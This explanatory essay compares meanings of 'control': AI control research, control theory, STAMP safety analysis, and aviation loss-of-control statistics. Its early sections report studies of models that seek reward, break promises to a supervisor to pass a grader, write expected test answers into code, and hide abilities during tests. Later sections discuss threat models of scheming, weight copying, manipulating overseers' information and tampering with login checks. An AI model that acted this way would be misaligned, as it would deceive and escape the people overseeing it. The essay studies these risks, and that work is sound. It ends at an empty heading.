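Models acquire their aims in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might score well because it is trying to do what its developers want, or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds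 of model behave the same way, so watching them won't reveal the difference.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fake news articles, company memos and other documents about which programming style the grader preferred and which style someone else preferred, such as OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader liked single quotation marks and the leadership liked double ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured

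grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader likes them − rate of single quotes when the leadership likes them

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, covers four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training on average across 14 sets of programming tasks, though the growth was clear on only some of them. When the documents pitted two other parties against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law, the gap changed comparatively little.

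Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A developer who had seen only the 9% figure might have concluded that the late checkpoint was fairly honest.

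To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The model's average gap was 86 percentage points, up from 33 before that training. The gap for a second cheating model rose only from 2 points to 15. The method also usually identified which party the researchers had trained a model to please, though it did less well when that party was users.

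In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the main result with the open model Olmo 3 during a training course, but the effect did not appear. One failure with a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning won't always produce reward-seeking.

### Why unwanted traits can spread

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* offers a way to predict which traits will spread, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation divides the change in a trait's average into selection, which depends on whether the trait goes along with success, and transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself. If the trait itself stays fixed, only selection matters:

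change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The average reward is then 0.42, and the covariance between reward and thinking about the grader is 0.018. If training favours attempts in exact proportion to their success, the share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader rises by 0.018/0.42, or about four points, to 14% after one round. After ten rounds it is 86%. This result doesn't depend on whether the developers wanted the trait, disliked it or knew about it.

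*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a test of the idea on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. An internal feature's initial correlation with correct answers helped predict whether the feature would become stronger or weaker, but not exactly how much.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward, because nearly every training task has a grader. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very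 rare. This is a problem for developers, who also use varied training to make models more capable.

A model might want a high score for its own sake (reward-seeking), or so that its developers don't retrain it before it can pursue some other aim (scheming). Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely do things nobody intended in order to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code, but that this misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent. Uuk and colleagues, who reviewed studies of systems released up to mid-2025, called loss of control "weakly plausible", which was a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

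But the argument for control requires only that developers can't rule out scheming, and the o3 study supports that fairly well. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to learn how it resolves conflicts over programming style, and they still don't know why it sides with the grader. More training might not settle the matter either. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model trained not to misbehave may learn only that this particular misbehaviour loses points.

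### How long safeguards can hold

Bostrom considered capability control only a stopgap. A model's options grow as it improves, while the abilities of the people reviewing its work stay much the same. Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people trying to control a superintelligence would be competing with something faster and more capable than they are, and would lose.

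The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has a different objection, which Uuk and colleagues summarise. A system can't follow every order literally, because someone could order it to disobey. Literal obedience would also be dangerous, so developers have to let the system interpret what people mean. But giving it more freedom to interpret makes it harder to predict, and Yampolskiy argues that people can't reliably control an unpredictable system.

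His argument applies mainly to control in the sense of directing. A company can keep a model away from a file without predicting what the model would have done with it. But unpredictability is still a problem for control in the security sense, because a red team has to find the model's best strategies before the model does.

Redwood Research says it expects safety to be impossible without alignment, or some other way of working on the model's insides, once AI is "wildly superintelligent". One of its defenders quotes the passage in the replies to *The Case Against AI Control Research*. Control depends on a fairly small gap in capability between the untrusted model and the people and weaker models that check it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks control would probably still reduce the risk from moderately superintelligent models, but he doesn't define "moderately".

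So control is meant for a limited period, which begins when models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe and ends when they can defeat the safeguards. Nobody knows how long that period will last, but it could be very short if models improve quickly. A company may find it hard to tell when the period has ended, because red-team tests get less reliable as models become more capable than the people running the tests.

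The company also needs a plan for what comes next. One defender of control suggests using the period to develop trustworthy AI systems that are not superintelligent but can take over safety research from humans. The company would have to verify those systems' aims before the handover, which would require progress on the problem that made control necessary. A critic in the same discussion was nervous about trusting any AI system that much.

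### Useful work and its cost in speed

There is now some evidence that AI agents can do useful safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one processor, and tried to improve the model's scores on public tests. The agents' best methods beat those of twenty-eight experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

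The experiment didn't test control, but a company could probably restrict agents like these quite tightly, because they need a processor, a model to train and some published papers, but not customer records or the weights of the company's best model.

Safeguards slow the work down, and the share of speed lost grows as models get faster. Suppose an agent takes an hour to do what takes a person eight hours, and then waits 20 minutes for a reviewer. The review reduces the agent's speed from eight times the person's to six times, a loss of 25%. If the next model needs only six minutes for the same job, the same review reduces its speed from 80 times the person's to about 18 times, a loss of 77%. With a 20-minute review, even an agent that finished the job instantly would be only 24 times as fast as the person.

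A rival that skips the review gets the full 80-fold speed, so the company will be under pressure to review only a sample of the work, let a second model do the reviewing, or stop reviewing altogether. Safeguards that worked in a test won't help if the company switches them off to keep up. Uuk and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's warning that competition may lead people to hand over important decisions until they can no longer oversee those decisions in practice.

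Shlegeris's answer is to find safeguards that slow companies down less for the safety they provide. A company that loses 5% of its speed has much less reason to abandon a safeguard than one that loses 77%. But such safeguards may also speed up the race. One critic imagines a world in which scheming makes early models obviously unreliable for research. Companies would then have a commercial reason to slow down, and good control techniques would remove it. Shlegeris said this objection applies to almost anything that gives AI developers more options, but he didn't say it was wrong.

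### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that control addresses a fairly small part of the danger. He distinguishes early AI systems, which are roughly as capable as people, from superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence is much more likely to kill everyone, and that early systems matter mainly because developers will ask them how to align superintelligence.

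In the disaster Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks an early system for a way to align a superintelligence and gets what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't safely test the answer by building a superintelligence. Its researchers don't understand the problem well enough to find the mistake, so they believe they have a solution and go ahead.

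The early system in this story never schemes. In one variation, someone examines it and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, but its answer is still wrong. In another, the researchers ask it to find flaws in its own proposal, and it produces arguments that convince them but contain subtle errors.

Safeguards don't prevent this disaster, because the model never has to get past them. The company could decide that its researchers accepting a wrong solution is an unacceptable outcome, and try to test for it. But to score the test, it would need someone who could tell right solutions from wrong ones, and a company with such a person would be in much less danger.

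Chen and colleagues' agents don't settle the question, because public tests could show whether the agents had succeeded. The researchers contrast such tasks with ones that are hard to supervise. When a commenter suggested checking AI systems on problems with verifiable answers, Wentworth replied that he expects the same systems to make real breakthroughs in other fields and produce slop about alignment. Where graders can't tell good work from bad, training rewards whatever appeals to them. The o3 results give some support to this worry, since a model that seeks its grader's approval has a reason to produce work that merely looks right.

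Wentworth thinks 2% to 20% is a sensible estimate of the chance that an early system schemes successfully, but that most of the risk is elsewhere.

### Replies to Wentworth

Shlegeris agreed that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control, but was unconvinced that control should get less than about 20% of the effort in safety research. He thought stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research would clearly reduce the risk. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control. Such a model might produce slop on purpose, and control could help with that even if it can't help with unintentional mistakes.

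Other defenders pointed out that an escaped model could improve itself unobserved, or end up with someone who would use it to start a pandemic. Preventing an escape gives people more time to work on alignment, whether or not the model's own research is any good.

Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their disagreement but hadn't really argued about it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

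A commenter tried putting numbers on Wentworth's two stages. Suppose there is a 10% chance of disaster from early systems and, if people survive those, a 99% chance of disaster from superintelligence. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars spent on control would halve the first risk to 5%, and that the same money spent on alignment would reduce the risk from superintelligence to 98%. The last row of this table adds a possibility that the commenter left out:

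| Extra spending | Survive early systems | Survive superintelligence | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Control, if the models' work also helps with alignment | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |

The commenter concluded that both kinds of spending were well worth it, given what is at stake. But the alignment money does 18 times as much good as the control money, which supports Wentworth's view of where the effort should go. Control is slightly better than alignment only in the last row, where controlled models do research that makes superintelligence safer.

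The figures are invented, and they favour Wentworth's argument because they make superintelligence much more dangerous than early systems. If both risks were 10% and the money halved either one, control and alignment would be equally good investments even if the controlled models contributed nothing to alignment research. To support control, people who expect superintelligence to be nearly always fatal therefore need to believe that controlled models will do good alignment research. Less pessimistic people can support it just for preventing early disasters.

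The time that control gains may not help either. One critic pointed out that companies could use controlled models to build superintelligence faster as well as to make it safer, and thought control would make sense only alongside a plan to pause. Shlegeris answered that control isn't meant to be a complete plan. Another commenter worried that if control prevents small disasters, people might not become alarmed enough to take the larger danger seriously. The reply was that alignment research has the same drawback, and that control might catch a model attempting something harmful, which would alarm people without being a disaster.

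### Whether it is right to control another mind

Even if all four premises are true, controlling the model might still be wrong. Chin and colleagues summarise an argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022), who questions the assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad. Self-control is usually good, but control over others can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AI might be wrong. In a 2023 response, Vacek argues that people should have limited but considerable control over AI.

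The objection depends on whether an AI model has interests that control could harm, which nobody has established. If a model has no wish to copy its weights, it loses nothing when the company makes copying impossible. The case is harder if the model does want to leave, because the safeguards then stop it whether or not its reasons are good. Chin and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining control as people's ability to achieve their own goals, which doesn't always require direct control over AI systems.

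A commenter who agreed with Wentworth raised a similar worry. He described large-scale control as surveillance and enslavement, and a potential "moral horror". He would accept some of that to save the world, but doubted that control would save it. The moral objection is therefore partly a dispute about whether control works, because people who expect less from it will be less willing to accept the harm it may do.

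A defender of control replied that the techniques he had in mind didn't seem wrong unless it was wrong to frustrate an AI system's desire to take over. He also thought developers should try to find out what their models want and provide it where they can, for example by preserving a model's weights so they can compensate it later. He thought it would be a bad situation if the models still didn't want to work for any payment the company would offer. He didn't think control would make that situation notably worse, but acknowledged that it would weaken the models' bargaining position.

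## Control as feedback in control theory

An engineer who controls a heating system has to keep the room close to 20 degrees even though the weather keeps changing, the heater takes time to respond and the thermometer may be slightly wrong. The system has no aims of its own, so she doesn't need to ask whether it is deceiving her or whether she is wronging it.

*Overview of the Field*, a chapter of a report on control engineering, defines control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. Its examples range from fly-by-wire aircraft to the rules that manage internet traffic. In feedback control, a device repeatedly measures what a system is doing, compares this with what the system should be doing, and calculates and applies a correction.

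### The parts of a feedback loop

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Kalman calls the physical object to be controlled the "plant". His examples are a car, an aeroplane and a chemical reactor. The engineer can change the plant's inputs, such as the position of a car's accelerator, and directly measure its outputs, such as the car's speed.

A sensor measures the outputs, a controller uses the measurements to choose a correction, and an actuator carries it out. In a heated room, the room is the plant, the thermometer is the sensor, the thermostat's switch is the controller and the heater is the actuator. A disturbance is an outside influence on the plant, such as a cold wind.

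Peet's *Lecture 1*, a set of slides on control systems, distinguishes closed-loop controllers, which use sensors, from open-loop controllers, which don't. A heater on a timer is open-loop, so it can't respond if somebody leaves a window open.

A loop is stable if limited disturbances cause only limited errors. An unstable loop can greatly amplify a tiny disturbance, as when somebody holds a microphone in front of its loudspeaker and a faint sound grows into a howl.

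### A loop with one number

Let x be the deviation from the target, such as the number of degrees by which a room is too warm. At each step, the controller adds a correction u, and the outside world adds a disturbance d:

next x = x + u + d

Suppose the controller always tries to remove half the deviation, so that u = −0.5x. Then

next x = 0.5x + d

If there is no disturbance and the room starts 8 degrees too warm, the deviation falls to 4, then 2, then 1. If the room starts on target but a steady disturbance adds 1 degree per step, the deviation rises to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. At 2, the controller removes 1 degree per step and the disturbance adds 1 degree, so the deviation stays constant.

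If each disturbance is at most 1 in either direction, no sequence of disturbances, however carefully chosen, can hold the deviation at any level above 2. A deviation that starts at 2 or less stays at 2 or less, because half of 2, plus 1, is 2. If the deviation starts above 2, the excess over 2 at least halves at every step.

A better controller can remove the steady deviation too. According to *Overview of the Field*, drivers could see this happen with cruise control, introduced in 1958. The car slows at the start of a hill, then gradually regains its speed because the controller also responds to accumulated error. Engineers call this response integral action.

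The engineer may not know exactly how the plant will respond either. Suppose the heating equipment delivers between half and one and a half times the correction the controller calculates. In the worst case, each correction removes only a quarter of the deviation, and the limit rises from 2 to 4. Robust control, which engineers developed in the 1980s, provides such guarantees for a set of possible systems.

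Feedback can also make deviations larger. If a controller were set to correct half of each deviation but the equipment delivered five times that correction, a deviation of 1 would become −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and the swings would keep growing.

### When the sensor reads 5 too low

Now suppose there is no disturbance and the equipment works perfectly, but the sensor reads 5 too low. The room starts exactly on target.

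| Step | True deviation | Sensor reading | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −2.5 | +1.25 |
| 2 | 3.75 | −1.25 | +0.625 |
| 3 | 4.375 | −0.625 | +0.3125 |
| In the long run | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The room ends up 5 degrees too warm while the display shows it on target. The controller caused the whole deviation by responding correctly to a false reading. Integral action wouldn't help, because it would also bring the measured deviation to zero and leave the true deviation at 5 degrees.

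The controller can't detect the mistake from its readings. A room that is 5 degrees too warm, with a sensor that reads 5 too low, produces the same readings as a room on target with an accurate sensor. Control theorists would call the sensor's error unobservable. A system is observable if its outputs, measured over some period, are enough to work out its state. Kalman defines the state as the smallest set of numbers needed to predict the system's future behaviour. Gilbert (1963) points out that a system that isn't observable can behave in ways that nobody can detect from the available outputs. A second thermometer, known to be accurate, would make the error observable.

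Kalman calls a state controllable if some control signal can bring the plant from that state to its target in a finite time. The one-number loop is controllable, since a correction of −x would remove any deviation in a single step. If one dial sets the heating in two identical rooms, and one room starts two degrees warmer than the other, that state is not controllable. The dial can warm or cool both rooms, but no setting will bring both to exactly 20 degrees at the same time. If the only thermometer shows the average of the two rooms, the difference between them is also unobservable.

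In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) showed that the relation between inputs and outputs reveals only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable, and may not even reveal whether the system is stable. His proof covers linear systems, in which the effects of separate inputs add up. AI models are not linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but a scheming model presents a similar difficulty when its outputs match those of an aligned model.

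An engineer wants a plant to be controllable because she chooses its inputs. A company that uses an untrusted model, by contrast, wants no series of the model's actions to be able to bring the deployment into a harmful state. Li, Feng and Sun use "controllability" in a different sense, to mean people's ability to interrupt or override a running system.

### Where the adversary makes a difference

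It would be wrong to say that engineers plan for average conditions and security specialists for the worst case. The guarantee for the one-number loop is also about the worst case:

- **Robust control:** for every series of disturbances no larger than 1, the deviation will not stay above 2.
- **Security sense:** for every strategy open to the model, the chance of the named harm is below the limit.

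Robust control would cope with an adversary who chose the disturbances, provided that they never exceeded 1. If the disturbance is the weather, the engineer can estimate this limit from past records, and the weather won't change in response to her estimate. If an adversary causes the disturbance, something has to enforce the limit, such as a metal stop that prevents a vent from opening too far. If the adversary removes the stop and the largest possible disturbance rises to 3, the worst steady deviation rises to 6.

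The adversary could also leave the vent alone and alter the sensor. If the sensor reads 100 degrees too low, the controller will drive the true deviation to 100 degrees. If the adversary freezes the reading at zero, the controller will stop making corrections, and a steady disturbance of 1 will add one degree per step indefinitely. The disturbance is still within its limit, but the guarantee fails because it depends on a working sensor.

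An engineer can allow for false sensor readings if she knows how large the errors can be. In the example, with sensor errors of up to 5 and disturbances of up to 1, the steady deviation is at most 7. Control theorists also use differential games, the mathematics of opponents who keep responding to each other. Control theory can therefore handle an adversary whose powers have a known limit. But someone has to make sure that the limit is real, and much of control in the security sense consists of doing so while an adversary looks for a way past it.

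In the coding agent example, permissions limit what the agent can do, much as the stop limits the vent, unless the agent finds a flaw like the one in the merge program. The reviewer's information about a proposal, like a sensor reading, is supposed to show what is going on. But some of that information is an explanation that the agent wrote, whereas a thermometer measures the effect of a cold wind directly.

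### Requisite variety

A controller must also have enough capacity to counteract the disturbances it faces. Chin and colleagues trace this requirement to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety. "Variety" here includes the strength, speed and range of a system's responses. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, or a thermostat may take readings too rarely to detect one.

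In the one-number loop, suppose the actuator can't make a correction larger than 0.8. With a steady disturbance of 1, the deviation will rise to 1.6, where the actuator reaches its limit, and then keep growing by 0.2 per step. The sensor and the controller both work, but the loop can't keep the deviation within any bound.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will actually do, its effective variety. In 2014, for example, the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, and when an incident happened outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on France and Italy. Its aircraft could presumably have responded at night, but nobody was on duty. A random emergency might occur during business hours, but an adversary who knew the timetable could choose to act outside them.

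Ashby's law suggests two ways to make a coding agent safer. The company can increase the variety of its safeguards, such as by having reviewers available at night, or it can reduce the variety of harmful things the agent can do by removing permissions. The second approach may be easier if the agent is better at inventing new attacks than the company is at inventing responses.

### STAMP and accidents without broken parts

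People can also be part of a feedback loop. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats organisations and their machines as control systems. A system is safe as long as it stays within its safety constraints. Accidents happen when the people or devices responsible for enforcing those constraints fail to do so, which can happen even if every part works as its designers intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STAMP to AI.

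An associated method, STPA, helps analysts look for such failures in advance. They list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to those losses, draw the control loops, and consider how each command could be unsafe. Then they look for the causes. For a company's order to halt its coding agent, the dangers might be:

- Nobody gives the order, perhaps because the company depends on the agent's work.
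- Someone gives the order unnecessarily, and the agent leaves a vital repair half finished.
- The order comes too late, after the agent has copied the model's weights.
- Someone restarts the agent before anyone knows what went wrong.

One possible cause is a mistake in the controller's process model, which is its representation of the plant. In the heating example, the mistake was to treat the sensor as accurate. Barrett and colleagues describe staff who underestimate an AI system because it hid its abilities during tests, and therefore choose safeguards meant for a weaker system.

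The STAMP analysis concentrates on a simple loop in which a human controls a system containing an AI while that system is in use. Some of the causes of failure it lists could not come from a physical disturbance such as a cold wind. For example, the AI might manipulate the information that reaches the human, or interfere with the login check so that it treats a genuine operator as an impostor. STAMP can therefore describe an adversary that alters the sensor, even though its basic model is a feedback loop.

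But the list also includes an AI that disobeys an order because obeying would be dangerous. The human has lost some control in the feedback sense, since the order had no effect. In the security sense, the refusal matters only if it makes the named harm more likely.

Barrett and colleagues tried their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats. They found it straightforward to use, and many of the general causes applied. This is modest evidence because they invented the case and tested the method themselves. They acknowledge that no method of this kind is guaranteed to find every route to an accident. A company would still need a red team to find out how likely each route is to work.

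Their analysis leaves out a good deal:

- how to align AI systems, and whether developers should build or deploy more capable ones
- the design and training of the AI
- the managers and regulators above the human controller, except for their effect on safety constraints
- interactions between AI systems, including collusion
- AI systems that act as the controller or assist a human one
- people who deliberately undermine control

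These exclusions leave out much of what the security sense of control is meant to cover. For example, they rule out a watchdog model, because it would be part of the controller, and an outsider who hijacks an agent, because that person is deliberately undermining control. Barrett and colleagues plan to add more kinds of loop, but they say it is an open question whether the framework would work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

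### Losing control when no AI gains it

Chin and colleagues start with what people want to achieve and ask what could stop them. They define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. This excludes any goal that is "a foregone conclusion", so nobody controls the sunrise. Someone who wins the lottery honestly isn't in control either, because they couldn't do it reliably. The definition is deliberately broader than an engineer's, so that it can apply to a teacher or a government.

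They set out four conditions for being in control:

1. People can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
2. They have a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
3. The loop has requisite variety.
4. The people and systems they rely on have goals that fit well enough with their own.

Control theory deals mainly with the loop and its variety. A thermostat's owner sets its target, and the thermostat has no goals that could conflict with hers. A delivery company has to consider all four conditions, because a driver might decide to steal the parcels. The company could dictate every turn the driver takes, but then he couldn't go round a closed road. Chin and colleagues point out that enforcing alignment often reduces variety in this way.

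AI can undermine any of the four conditions without taking control of anything. An AI fault that shuts down communications could prevent a government from meeting to set goals. Sensing gets worse if researchers replace opinion polls with less accurate AI simulations. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount against company policy, so its apparent goal of being helpful conflicted with the airline's goals.

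The clearest example involves requisite variety. AI has made poor research papers easy to produce, and the volume has overwhelmed the people who check them. One online archive now accepts review articles in computer science only if they have already passed peer review. Suppose an archive's moderators can check 100 papers a day, and submissions rise from 90 a day to 150. The backlog will grow by 50 papers a day and reach 1,500 after a month. The moderators have lost control of their queue, just as the weak actuator lost control of the temperature. This can happen without any AI system taking over the archive or having any aims.

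People can also lose variety by relying on AI, even when the AI gains none. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants worked on fractions with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. The participants then solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%.

Several organisations can also lose control at once. Chin and colleagues report that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A failure at one of those companies could disrupt many of its customers on the same day, without giving anyone else more control.

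A company could therefore control its coding agent perfectly in the security sense and still lose control in this broader sense, if its programmers forget how to repair the software themselves. But the definition is so broad that it also counts a lorry skidding on a wet road and a tourist missing a flight as losses of control. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The tourist can no longer control whether she catches her flight, but if she books a later one, she may still control whether she gets to her holiday.

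## Control in aviation and nuclear work

Chin and colleagues propose a broad sense of control, in which a tourist who misses her flight has lost some control. Aviation officials use "loss of control" much more narrowly, for something that happens to the aircraft. Nuclear officials use "control" for several different jobs, such as regulating a chain reaction, keeping track of plutonium and preventing anyone from firing a weapon without permission.

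### Loss of control in flight

Accident investigators sort accidents into categories so that they can compare them across countries. *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) is a standard list from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of government officials and industry leaders, and ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. It defines loss of control in flight (LOC-I) as losing control of an aircraft in the air or deviating from the intended flight path. The first half of the definition is circular, and the second half would cover a pilot who drifts slightly off course. CAST/ICAO therefore add that LOC-I is an extreme form of deviation. Their examples include stalls and swinging motions that pilots cause themselves, which resemble the repeated overcorrections of the heating system.

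The airlines' trade body, IATA, has a stricter definition, in which the crew can't maintain control and the deviation is "unrecoverable". *Loss of Control In Flight* (Bromfield and Landry, 2019) compares both with a definition that a US joint safety team adopted in 2000, and proposes a new one.

| Source | What counts as loss of control | Does it still count if the crew recovers? |
|---|---|---|
| CAST/ICAO | Losing control, or an extreme deviation from the intended path | Yes |
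| IATA | The crew can't maintain control, and the deviation is unrecoverable | No |
| US joint safety team | A significant, unintended departure from controlled flight, the operating envelope or usual attitudes, in the air or on the ground | Yes |
| Bromfield and Landry | A deviation that seriously threatens the people on board or the aircraft | Yes |

If an airliner stalls at 30,000 feet and the crew regains control at 25,000 feet with nobody hurt, the crew lost control by every definition except IATA's, which rules out recovery. Bromfield and Landry object that studying only unrecoverable cases leaves out useful evidence, because crews who recover can explain what they did. They say most definitions exclude recovered cases, but among the wordings they compare, only IATA's does so explicitly.

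LOC-I accidents are rare but deadly. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents involving large commercial jets from 2016 to 2025. LOC-I caused six of them (19%), but those six accounted for 428 of the 1,115 deaths on board (38%). IATA's *Annual Safety Report*, which also covers propeller aircraft, attributes more than 37% of the past decade's fatal accidents to LOC-I. An older ICAO page, *Loss of Control In-Flight (LOC-I)*, puts LOC-I's average share of deaths in scheduled air transport at a quarter.

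The number of LOC-I accidents counted for 2025 depends heavily on classification. IATA (2026) reports none that year, for only the second time. In July 2026, however, ICAO attributed nearly a third of the fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to LOC-I. IATA had put the Air India crash in Ahmedabad, which killed 241 people on board, under "Other End State", a category it uses partly for accidents it has too little information to classify. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) places 279 of the year's 394 deaths on board in that category. IATA's count of zero therefore doesn't rule out that some of those deaths happened because a crew lost control.

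### The flight envelope and recovery

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres in which an aircraft can fly safely. If it flies too fast, the air may damage its structure. If it flies too slowly, the wings have to meet the air at a steeper angle to hold it up, and beyond a certain angle they stall, which means that they lose much of their lift. The limits also change with what the pilot is doing. In a turn at constant height,

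stall speed = stall speed in level flight / √cos(bank angle)

An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight will stall at 143 knots in a 45-degree bank and at 170 knots in a 60-degree bank. A pilot flying at 150 knots can therefore leave the envelope just by tightening a turn.

Investigators can use such limits to identify a loss of control without knowing what the pilot intended. The researchers Wilborn and Foster treat a loss of control as confirmed when an aircraft leaves three or more operating envelopes. Bromfield and Landry, who describe this test, think it gives little guidance on prevention because it measures the results of losing control rather than the causes.

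An upset is a milder event, in which an aircraft unintentionally goes beyond what crews normally experience in service or training. To return to controlled flight, the crew has to recognise what is happening and respond correctly. They also need enough height, and controls powerful enough to correct the motion without breaking the aircraft. Pilots usually recover from a stall by lowering the nose, so that the aircraft descends and gains speed. If this takes 3,000 feet, a crew can do it at 30,000 feet but not at 1,000. Bromfield and Landry cite IATA figures of 0.68 LOC-I accidents per million flights over five years for propeller airliners, which tend to fly lower and slower than jets, and 0.09 for jets. They think ice and gusts also contribute.

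In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It had plenty of height and fell for more than three minutes, but the crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

ICAO has supported upset recovery training since 2015, but warns that loss-of-control in-flight (LOC-I) accidents develop quickly and leave little opportunity to recover. Crews practise recovery, but airlines put most of their effort into preventing loss of control.

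### The pilot in command and the air traffic controller

The pilot in command is responsible for a flight whether or not she is moving the controls. International rules give her final authority over the aircraft and let her depart from the rules of the air when this is absolutely necessary for safety. An autopilot can control the aircraft in the engineering sense while she remains in command.

Air traffic controllers tell crews where and when to fly, mainly to keep aircraft apart, and pilots steer the aircraft according to those instructions. CAST/ICAO class an accidental departure from the instructions as a navigation error, but exempt a pilot in command who departs from them deliberately in an emergency.

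Air traffic control can lose separation, the required distance between aircraft. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. IATA counts this as a mid-air collision, not a loss of control.

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which can issue instructions to climb or descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a controller told a Russian crew to descend while their TCAS was instructing them to climb. They followed the controller, the crew of the other aircraft followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and 71 people died in the collision. International guidance now calls for crews to follow TCAS if it conflicts with the controller. In such conflicts, people are safer if the automatic instruction takes priority over the human one, even though the pilot in command keeps her authority.

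### When a controlled aircraft hits the ground

On 24 July 2025 an Antonov An-24 flew into the ground about 15 kilometres short of its runway in Russia, killing 48 people. IATA classed the accident as controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). CAST/ICAO define CFIT as a collision or near collision in flight with the ground, water or an obstacle, without any sign that the crew had lost control.

In a typical controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accident, the pilots could have turned or climbed at any time, but they didn't know how close the ground was. CFIT caused 16% of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, according to IATA. Boeing counts only one CFIT accident among the 31 fatal accidents involving large jets.

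Airliners carry a system that compares their position with a map of the terrain and warns the crew if they are too close. For this to work, the map has to be up to date, which IATA checks in its safety audits, and the position has to be correct. Reports of GPS spoofing, in which someone transmits false satellite signals, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. A pilot who believed a false position could follow her planned course on the display while flying somewhere else.

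Control in this sense is therefore neither enough for safety nor always necessary for it. CAST/ICAO point out that a crew may lose control during a deliberate manoeuvre, such as stall practice, which is fairly safe if the instructor has allowed enough height. An aviation official who hears that an AI model is "under control" might reasonably ask whether it is also safe. In the security sense, the claim already includes safety from the harms the company has named, but she would still need to ask which harms those are.

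Neither LOC-I nor CFIT covers a pilot who crashes on purpose. CAST/ICAO put suicide, hijacking and sabotage in a separate security category, and Boeing excludes hostile acts from its statistics. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into the French Alps, killing 150 people. The aircraft responded to his commands, so in the engineering sense it was under control until it hit the mountain. Of the aviation disasters described here, this one most resembles harm by a scheming model, and someone who studied only loss-of-control statistics would miss it.

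The captain couldn't get back in because airlines had strengthened their cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* addresses such conflicts by requiring designers to integrate safety and security measures so that neither compromises the other.

### The three safety functions of a reactor

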